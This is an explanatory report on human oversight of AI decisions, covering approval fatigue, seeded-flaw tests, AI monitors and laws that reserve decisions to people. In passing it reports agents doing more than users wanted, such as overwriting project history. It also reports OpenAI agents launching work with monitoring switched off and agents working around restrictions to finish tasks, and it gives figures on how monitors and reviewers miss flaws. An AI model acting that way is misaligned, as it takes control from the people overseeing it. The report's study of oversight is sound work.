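Even accurate approval prompts often omit information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that script contains. Similarly, a board member would learn very little from a request to open gate 2 by 40 centimetres unless it included the resulting river level in town.

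Competence is harder to maintain, because using the system can erode it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to step in when they are most needed. Ghanem proposes scheduling regular work without the machine. At the dam, the engineers could plan one release a month by hand.

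The power to refuse seems to affect how people see their part in the outcome. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people who oversaw a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. A clinician whose manager counts every departure from the software's advice has the right to refuse it, but may not feel able to.

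### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

The best data on routine approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts. A high approval rate makes sense because most of the commands are probably safe, but Anthropic also suspects that many users click without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

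To test whether people would catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier, not a person, reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers stopped about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. Testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the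 start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the agent and the classifier, and in the announcement it explains why it made auto mode the default for most of its individual and team plans. Fewer interruptions also let the agent do more work. The test probably underestimates careful users, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had none of their own code to lose. Even so, sampling error is only about two percentage points, and the 75-point gap is too large to dismiss as a flaw in the design.

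The company's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and some may switch to manual approval because the work is risky. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer who does this when he works on live infrastructure.

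The classifier also did somewhat worse on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that it missed 17 percent of 52 cases where an agent went further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A request to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In August, the company still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

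People can also do much better than 13.6 percent. In Yan's study, participants who had to approve or reject each action blocked about 60 percent of the unrequested ones. They saw only 18 prompts in plain language, and supervising the assistant was their whole task. They were also selective, and only 21 percent approved a public post about the user's travels, while 88 percent approved a call to the airport. But participants felt about equally in control under all three designs Yan tested, although the designs gave different levels of protection. An authority therefore can't test its approval step by asking reviewers whether they feel in control.

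### Approving plans instead of prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of individual prompts. A plan explains what the agent is trying to do before the work starts, so users can compare it with what they wanted. People also have the most to add in making this comparison, because the classifier's main weakness was in judging what users had consented to.

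The 39 percent figure shows that people engage with plans, which they must do before they can catch dangerous steps. It does not measure how often they catch them, since a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another design. Anthropic reports no test in which it planted dangerous steps in plans.

Plans can also reveal combinations of permitted steps that are forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that people cannot see these combinations when they approve one action at a time. At the river authority, one approval might let an agent copy residents' addresses into a shared folder, and another might let it open the folder to a contractor. Neither prompt would show that the contractor is about to receive the addresses. A complete log would include both steps, but someone would have to piece them together to notice.

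Moving approval to the plan creates a different risk, that the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. The authority would therefore need access controls that hold the agent to the approved plan, and a second approval before any irreversible action. The prompt for that approval could restate what the user asked for, name the exact action and add up the effects of the steps so far, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recommends.

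Asking for approval less often may also make the remaining requests more effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends a person five actions a day to review with one that sends 500. The second can produce worse results because routine requests use up the attention a person needs to catch a dangerous one. This conclusion comes from modelling, not from a study of people, but it fits the decline among Anthropic's testers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes submissions to the US government in which Microsoft argues for sending people only the uncertain or higher-impact actions, and Perplexity and Anthropic both name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit this fatigue.

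Companies should also be careful what they infer from past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Software that stops asking for permission after 50 approvals might be treating a tired user's clicks as a considered policy. Mitchell and colleagues raise a related concern about training, since a company that trains its next model on such approvals could reinforce the behaviour that reviewers failed to stop.

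### Planting known flaws

Anthropic's experiment was a seeded-flaw test, which plants known bad proposals among real ones to measure how many reviewers catch. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wants the leading AI companies to run such tests on their own staff. Its November 2026 report, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, proposes several measures that governments could ask for, four of which show whether people are still reviewing and deciding:

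- the share of planted flaws, such as a hidden way into a program, that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers
- the time from an agent's action until people have reviewed it and repaired the problem
- the share of planted bad proposals that people override when a decision is reserved for them
- a description of any case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision anyway

American regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and measures how many they spot. Clinical laboratories face sanctions unless they process test samples alongside those from real patients, without knowing the results the tester already has.

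Both precedents put the test inside ordinary work so that it can measure ordinary attention. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cautions that the results probably overstate what reviewers catch in practice, because people who suspect a test are likely to look harder. A test at a dam also needs a safeguard that a test with X-ray images does not. If the board approved a planted release plan, an operator might carry it out, so someone who knows about the test would have to withdraw the plan first.

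Suppose the river authority plants 200 flaws among a year's proposals and its reviewers catch 30. The catch rate is 30/200 = 15 percent, and its standard error is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.025

The 95 percent margin is about twice that, so the true rate is probably between 10 and 20 percent. If the reviewers catch 20 of 200 the following year, the authority can't conclude they have become worse, because chance could easily produce that difference. The calculation also treats the 200 flaws as independent. If one tired reviewer handled half of them, or if most were variations on the same trick, the real uncertainty would be larger. The authority should also count the sound proposals that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 200 flaws.

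Reserved decisions are much harder to test this way because there are few of them. A board that meets weekly might tolerate ten planted plans a year. If it caught eight, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate would be about 49 to 94 percent, so the board could be mediocre or excellent. The authority would need several years of results, or drills outside the normal meetings, where members would know they were being tested.

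The method also needs flaws that everyone would agree are flaws. In Anthropic's trial, agents steered specialists toward one defensible option over another, and the method would not have detected this because neither option was wrong.

### How much people review, and how quickly

OpenAI and Anthropic rely mostly on AI monitors to watch their internal agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* calculates from the companies' own disclosures that between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of OpenAI's internal coding sessions went to people for review, or one to ten in every 100,000.

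The estimate for Anthropic is even lower. Its monitors flag 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, so its agents must produce between 50 and 100 million a week on the platform the company measures. People read about 50 a week, which is at most one in a million. These figures describe safety review, so they do not show how often engineers check their own agents' work.

Having people read only a tiny share of the transcripts would be acceptable if the monitors missed almost nothing. Reading flagged transcripts cannot establish that, because it reveals false alarms but not the problems that the monitors failed to flag. Reading 50 random unflagged transcripts a week would hardly help. If one in 100,000 contained a serious problem, reviewers would need about 2,000 weeks on average to find one. Planting flaws avoids this difficulty because the testers already know where they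 are.

Companies have begun to test their automated monitors this way. Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, no company has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate this human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. The gap exists regardless of who fills it, though Apollo runs such tests for AI companies and could gain business if governments required them.

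Speed also matters, because an agent can keep working while people decide what to do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides the delay into the time before a monitor raises a flag, the time before a person starts reviewing it, and the time before someone fixes the problem. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. An agent that took one step every ten seconds would have taken about 1,000 steps by then. A company that published only its response time could accurately report three minutes for this incident, but that figure would leave out most of the delay.

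Delays also grow when many flags arrive together. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and Anthropic's reviewers kept to 50 transcripts a week, they would need 100 weeks to clear them. They would surely work faster in an emergency, but nobody knows whether that would be fast enough. If review times suddenly lengthened, that could therefore warn a government that a company's reviewers are no longer keeping up.

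### When both checks miss the same flaws

An organisation that uses both an AI monitor and a human reviewer may expect each to catch what the other misses. Suppose the monitor misses 20 of 200 planted flaws and the reviewer misses 40. If their mistakes are unrelated, the reviewer should miss a fifth of the 20 flaws that the monitor missed, so only four get past both.

Now suppose the monitor's 20 misses all look like routine maintenance, and the reviewer misses 18 of them. Their separate scores are still 90 and 80 percent, but 18 flaws get through instead of four. Ghanem uses a standard result about software failures to describe this effect for systems that write and check code. Applied to two checks, it becomes

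P(both miss) = P(monitor misses) × P(reviewer misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the same flaws are hard for both. It is zero in the first case and 0.09 − 0.02 = 0.07 in the second, which is more than three times the product of the two miss rates.

We can check this with data from Anthropic's experiment. The company also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. The other two numbers follow by subtraction.

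| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers stopped six of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. At their overall rate of 13.6 percent, they would have stopped about 16. Adding a person to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Some of these 116 commands were probably harder to recognise as dangerous. In practice, people and the classifier could miss even more of the same commands, because a reviewer who sees that the classifier has allowed a command may be less inclined to question it.

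A second monitor from another company may help less than expected. Ghanem cites a study of code written by twelve models, in which a majority vote among five of them achieved less than half the improvement expected if their errors had been unrelated. Ordinary software that checks a plan against fixed rules is less likely to share the first monitor's errors. At the dam, a short program could recalculate the water balance for every proposed release, applying the same check however routine the plan sounded. The program could not check whether the plan was fair to the farmers, so people could spend their time on that question instead of repeating the monitor's work.

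### What an override rate means

Organisations often cite the share of AI recommendations that people reject as evidence of oversight. The figure is easy to collect, but it means little unless the organisation also knows how often the AI is wrong.

An override rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer catches flawed recommendations. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them flawed. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 20 has an override rate of 2 percent, but so does one who rejects 20 at random and will usually stop none of the flawed ones. A third reviewer, who fears blame, rejects 300 and looks the most vigilant, although at least 280 of those recommendations were sound. The 97 percent approval rate in Claude Code is ambiguous for the same reason. That rate would be ideal if 3 percent of the commands were unacceptable and users rejected exactly those. Only the planted commands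 showed how much users were missing.

Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not really reviewing. That is a fair conclusion after thousands of decisions, but not after a few. If the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, there is a 61 percent chance that it makes no mistakes in 50 decisions, and even a perfect reviewer would have nothing to reject. An authority can learn more by comparing several measures. If review times fall from ten minutes to one and the override rate stays the same, the reviewers may have become more skilled or may have stopped reading. The authority could tell which by measuring how many planted flaws they catch.

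An override rate also leaves out every decision that never reached a person, so *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* asks for a record of decisions reserved for people that AI agents made anyway. Anthropic could not yet keep a full record, because it has said only that it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" in its AI research, without naming them. Violations may also go unnoticed. OpenAI's agents have in some cases launched work with the monitoring switched off, and a company that relied on the same monitoring for its records could honestly report no violations. The river authority can keep a record that does not depend on the AI, because the gate controller logs every movement. Once a month, a clerk could compare that log with the board's orders and ask who approved any release that doesn't match.

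## Laws that reserve decisions to people

A river authority that reserves decisions about water releases for its board can drop the rule at its next meeting. A law is harder to repeal, and it can give a regulator or a court the power to enforce the rule. Existing laws and government policies vary widely in which decisions they reserve for people and in the consequences of a breach. Where the table gives two amounts for a fine, the higher one is the limit.

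| Law or policy | What it reserves | To whom | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, with exceptions | Someone with a meaningful part in the decision | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and compensation |
| UK data protection law, Article 22C | For most decisions, only a review on request | Someone who can change the result | Fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and compensation |
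| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The power to override or stop a high-risk system | Overseers chosen by the organisation that uses it | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California's Physicians Make Decisions Act | Refusing, delaying or reducing care as medically unnecessary | A physician or other qualified, licensed professional | Penalties from state regulators; a health plan's wilful breach can be a crime |
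| Illinois's law on AI in therapy | Therapeutic decisions and conversations | A licensed professional | Fines of up to $10,000 per violation |
| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate" judgement over the use of force | Commanders and operators | Action inside the department |
| US–China statement of 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Humans, with no office named | No penalty |

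### Rights against fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, which can include the refusal of a loan or a job. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The right covers only decisions about a particular person. It would not help a farmer whose field floods after a board follows an AI's ranking of water release plans, because the board did not make a decision about her in particular.

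The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's highest court dealt with a version of this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score worked, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got a proper explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA claimed not to have made the decision and the lender would not normally have the details of the score.

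The ruling depends on who has real authority over the decision, rather than who signs it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal, so the reliance was clear. The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so a lender that follows the score in 70 percent of cases can't be sure whether its reliance qualifies. A second ruling, on Dun & Bradstreet Austria in February 2025, strengthened the right to an explanation. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, a company cannot satisfy that right merely by handing over a complex description of its algorithm.

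The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an organisation may let software make most significant decisions alone if it provides the safeguards in the new Article 22C. It must tell people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they ask for it and let them contest the result. A rule closer to the old one still applies to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. While the bill was in Parliament, Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that for all other data it removed the right not to have computers make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. The law no longer limits software to advice for most decisions about people, but gives them a right to appeal to a person instead.

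People get these safeguards only if nobody was meaningfully involved in the original decision, and ministers may define "meaningful" by regulations that both Houses of Parliament approve. The Act requires much less human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. It treats those decisions as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision doesn't count as entirely automated if an officer has that opportunity but never uses it.

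In draft guidance of March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, asks for reviewers with enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, according to Inside Privacy. The ICO also says that designing a system does not count as involvement in its decisions. This affects organisations that would rather approve rules than individual decisions. For example, a bank whose directors had approved a lending model could not claim that they took part in each refusal. The ICO has not finalised the wording, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming in mid-November.

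Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), concluded that existing law is patchy and called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the bill would require approval for high-risk systems before use and make organisations say when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people. It would also prohibit very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including because they could evade human control.

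The committee also set a high standard for human review. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes its view that the "mere presence" of a person is not enough. Reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Many reviewers would probably fall short of that standard if they read the AI's recommendation first, since the specialists in Anthropic's trial mostly followed their agent without noticing its influence. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government had made no commitments when its two-month deadline to respond passed, although ministers are seeking an international "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI.

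### The duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. It also covers systems that only advise, unless they pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence the outcome. Developers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

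None of this requires a person to make each decision. Under Article 14 alone, software could reject a thousand job applicants without its overseer ever using the power to intervene. The Act comes closest to reserving a decision to people in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities where they consider the requirement disproportionate.

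The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July to postpone them. National Law Review and the Slovenian regulator AKOS both give 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. For systems built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is in 2028. Article 14 therefore has no enforcement record and won't have one for at least a year.

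McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says how to carry out this oversight, how to enforce it or who the person should be. The complaint about enforcement is overstated, since the Act provides for large fines. But the Act does not set a required level of performance, such as the share of planted errors that an overseer has to catch. A company could train its overseers and give them a stop button without knowing whether they notice errors.

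### Statutes that name the person who decides

Two American states have laws that specify which profession must make certain decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, covers disputes like the one in the nH Predict case. It bars an insurer's software from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

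The Act lets insurers approve care automatically because it reserves only decisions against the patient for doctors. This uses doctors' time efficiently. A river authority could copy this approach by letting software confirm water releases that would not flood anyone and sending the rest to its board.

Requiring a person to make a decision does not guarantee that they will consider each case. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. California's requirement to consider the patient's history makes such a quick review much harder to defend, but a regulator would have to examine the insurer's records to discover that one had taken place.

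Illinois passed its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, and to draft treatment plans if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. AI may not make therapeutic decisions independently, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. The Act is stricter than an ordinary advisory limit because it also bans some advice. In therapy the conversation is the treatment, so a chatbot that offers a client only suggestions is already treating them. The Act applies to services offered as therapy, so a general chatbot that makes no such claim may fall outside it, even if people use it for therapy.

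### Weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It does not ban these weapons, which it defines as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials have to review most such weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Some categories are exempt from this review, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary may waive it in cases of urgent military need.

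Human judgement in this sense can come long before the attack. A commander might send out a drone to destroy any enemy radar it finds in a certain area over the next two hours. The commander has judged the place, the time and the type of target, but the software picks the individual radar. A dam's board might adopt similar standing orders, but recognising a radar in a changing battle is much harder than detecting a failed turbine. The directive is only departmental policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

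Governments have been more definite about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. The next month, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

The statement by Biden and Xi is a political commitment that neither country can verify or enforce, and it covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not mention the systems that detect missiles, estimate an opponent's intentions or draw up the options. A president with a few minutes to respond to an AI's warning would keep formal authority over the decision but might have little practical control over it.

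United Nations General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but votes on them show wide support for limits and growing resistance from the United States. In December 2024, the Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further talks on autonomous weapons, and the United States voted in favour. In November 2025, its disarmament committee approved a similar resolution by 156 to 5, but the United States joined Russia in voting against it. The committee also approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, and both countries opposed that too. Voting against these texts suggests reluctance to accept rules from outside, not necessarily a desire to let software launch missiles.

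### Whether the rules have changed practice

Almost all enforcement so far has been under data protection law. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the removal of drivers from Uber's app over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that in several of them the human role was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied.

Uber later received a much larger fine of €825 million, which Rijo (2026) links to Article 22 in *Explaining automated decision-making*. In *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, Hennis (2026) concludes from the fine that the duty applies whether a company built its system or bought it. A fine of this size gives other companies a strong reason to document their reviews, but it provides no evidence about whether their reviewers then overturn more wrong decisions.

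Evidence from British employers is less encouraging. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on talks with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, reports that many of them were probably letting software reject candidates without meaningful human involvement or the safeguards the law requires. Inside Privacy notes that many of them had described the same tools as decision support. The old Article 22 still applied throughout that period, so years of a near-ban on fully automated decisions had apparently not stopped the practice. The employers volunteered for the talks and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings cannot show how common the practice is across the economy.

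Self-reported surveys of companies give a very different impression. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites research in which 84 percent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 2 percent reported no oversight. In 2024, 1 percent of British businesses reported automated decision-making. The ICO says many organisations label their systems "decision support" instead, which keeps them outside the definition. Both sets of figures could be accurate if companies count a glance at a score as a check.

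Regulators may still change this. Guildwise HQ's *Where a small business should stop automating* (2026) reports that the ICO wrote to 16 organisations that were probably automating recruitment decisions, and that these organisations committed to act on its recommendations. Lawyers at Technology's Legal Edge (2026) expect many employers to admit that they automate decisions and add the safeguards, because properly reviewing every candidate would be impractical. Rejected candidates would then gain rights that a token review had denied them, but software would still make the first decision.

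How well these laws work depends a lot on how actively the regulator pursues complaints. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accuse the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) of ignoring thousands of complaints and are threatening legal action.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules like these can do harm even when organisations obey them. His 2022 paper, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviews 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, and some require meaningful human input.

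Green argues that all of these policies assume people can spot an algorithm's mistakes and correct them. The research he reviews suggests that they cannot do so reliably. People accept bad advice and reject good advice, and explanations of the algorithm do not consistently help. If so, requiring a person to decide protects no one, but it lets an agency answer criticism of a flawed system by saying that a person always makes the final decision. The system then looks acceptable and stays in use. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on a front-line official rather than on whoever bought or built the system.

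Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify why an algorithm suits the decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The Joint Committee's call for prior approval of high-risk systems is a step toward this.

The first half of the argument has held up well. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, and radiologists at every level of experience did worse when given wrong suggestions. The ICO's findings also offer some support for the second half, since a nominal human role let employers see their automated decisions as something milder. It is harder to establish whether such rules cause governments to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected, because that would require comparing similar agencies with and without the rule.

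In the 2023 article *Humans in the Loop*, which Crick discusses, Rebecca Crootof and colleagues point out that catching errors is only one reason to include a person. A person can also justify a decision, take responsibility for it, slow the process down or deal with the people affected. A farmer may value the chance to explain her losses to a board member even if board members rarely find mistakes in a forecast. This answers Green only where the law states which purpose the person serves. If lawmakers promise the public that a rule will protect them from errors, they cannot defend it on grounds of dignity once errors get through.

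Johann Laux, whose 2024 paper Crick also cites, focuses on the institution rather than the individual reviewer. Reviewers may perform badly because they lack information, time or a reason to disagree, and an institution can change all three. The studies of approval support him to some extent. Yan's participants had fewer and clearer prompts than Anthropic's testers and did far better, although the two tasks were very different. Green could accept this, since he asks agencies for evidence and does not claim that oversight is impossible.

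The two sides disagree most about what would happen without the rules. Green's remedy works if an agency that cannot show effective oversight has to stop using the algorithm. But when Britain loosened its restrictions in 2026, it let organisations automate more decisions without requiring them to prove that their systems worked. A weak rule may be better than none if those are the only options. Lawmakers could avoid that choice by still requiring a person to decide, testing whether reviewers catch deliberately planted flaws, and suspending use of the system if they fail.

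### When a person signs but the advice decides

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) identifies a gap in who receives the four safeguards in Article 22C. Suppose two people apply for the same benefit and receive the same low score. Software rejects the first automatically, and she gets all four safeguards. An official reads the second applicant's file for ten minutes, finds the score persuasive and signs the rejection. If that counts as meaningful involvement, the second applicant gets none of them, although the score settled both cases. The gap is wide because most organisations keep a person somewhere in the process. According to the ICO's impact assessment, 55 percent of AI applications in British financial firms involve automated decision-making, but only 2 percent are fully autonomous.

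The SCHUFA judgment narrows the gap in the EU, but it came after Brexit and does not bind British courts. Article 86 of the AI Act will also help, by entitling people to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk system, even if a person made the decision. The article excludes critical infrastructure, so it would probably not help people downstream of a dam.

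In Britain, delli Santi (2025), in *Briefing*, proposed on behalf of the Open Rights Group that Parliament extend the rights in Article 22 to partly automated decisions, but Parliament did not. Such a law would need a threshold, because officials use software for almost everything and few people would want a formal right to contest minor uses such as spell-checking.

Huq's solution uses an existing rule. In 1976, the House of Lords heard a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to follow an earlier plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had put the right question to himself and then taken reasonable steps to get the information he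 needed to answer it. The education secretary had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without the teachers, and the House of Lords ruled against him.

When an authority takes advice from AI, this duty to inquire would cover the AI system as well as the case. Huq argues that an authority that relies heavily on a system should find out whether it is suitable and reliable, and that heavier reliance calls for more inquiry. Before following the top-ranked release plan, the dam's board might have to ask how accurate the forecasts were in past storms, when anyone last surveyed the riverbed and whether staff tested the latest update. Browne Jacobson, a law firm that advises councils, warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain the origin, relevance or quality of important inputs.

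A 2020 case shows that judges will examine whether a human check is adequate, although the case concerned a different legal duty. South Wales Police used facial recognition in public places, and an officer reviewed each match before anyone acted on it. The Court of Appeal held that, despite this review, the force had broken its equality duty because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

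The duty to inquire is currently fairly weak. In the *Plantagenet Alliance* case of 2014, about where to rebury Richard III, the court explained that authorities mainly decide for themselves how much to investigate. Judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this test is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where it threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing test is adequate, because an official who relies on an AI system needs facts about it to decide rationally. A board that had read the vendor's accuracy figures but never checked them might well pass the existing test and fail a stricter one.

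Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines two tools that help officials with asylum claims. It found no adequate assessment of whether the tools discriminated or how they affected the quality of decisions, and too little protection against inaccurate information entering the process. An official still decides each claim, so Article 22C would offer little protection if that official's review is meaningful. The opinion is legal advice, not a judgment, and a court might be more lenient.

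Even if a claim succeeded, the court would normally cancel the decision and send it back to the authority, which could then make proper inquiries and reach the same result. The duty applies only to public bodies, so it would not help someone whom a private employer or lender had turned down.

Claimants also need to know that AI was involved before they can ask what the official knew about it. Central government departments must publish details of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public in a register, which listed more than 100 systems in November 2025. Someone refused a benefit would still have to find the right entry and show that the tool was involved in their case.

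## What the human decision costs in speed and accuracy

When a person makes the decision, the work waits for their answer, which may be worse than the one the AI would have given. This is true even where the law requires a person to decide.

### The argument that tools become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to Karnofsky's case for tool AI, Gwern (2016) argues that the loss of speed and accuracy will push people to give up the limit. Gwern expects buyers to prefer agents, because they want results and a person who approves each step slows them down, and expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. Learning involves choices, and a system that makes them well gets more out of its data and computing power.

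The claim about intelligence starts from the fact that an agent can always decline to act, and can then do everything a tool can. An agent should therefore match a tool where acting is useless and beat it where acting helps. Gwern adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. The incidents of 2026, in which agents worked around restrictions to finish their tasks, suggest that developers cannot take this condition for granted.

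Gwern then lists the choices a system could make, and events since 2016 support some parts of the list better than others.

Gwern was right that systems would gain from choosing how to compute. Leading language models use a mechanism called attention to focus on the relevant parts of their input, and since 2024 "reasoning" models have spent more computation on harder questions. Neither choice affects anything outside the computer, so the AI at a dam could do both and still only give advice.

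The evidence on whether AI systems learn better by choosing their own data is mixed. Gwern predicted that a system that requests the examples it most needs would outperform one that learns from a fixed collection. For several years, though, the largest gains came from training models to predict a huge fixed collection of text, which is how one might build a tool rather than an agent. Gwern later noted that a model trained this way could imitate agents surprisingly well, since people had written the text while pursuing goals. Companies have also moved towards Gwern's original prediction. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, AI agents now do much of the work of generating and filtering training data, and of scoring a model's answers in later training.

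Automated design has progressed more slowly. Gwern quotes the researcher François Chollet, who predicted in 2019 that within a decade automated search would replace the hand-made training tricks of the previous few years. Most leading language models use the transformer, a type of network that people designed in 2017. But coding agents may automate design in another way. They led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

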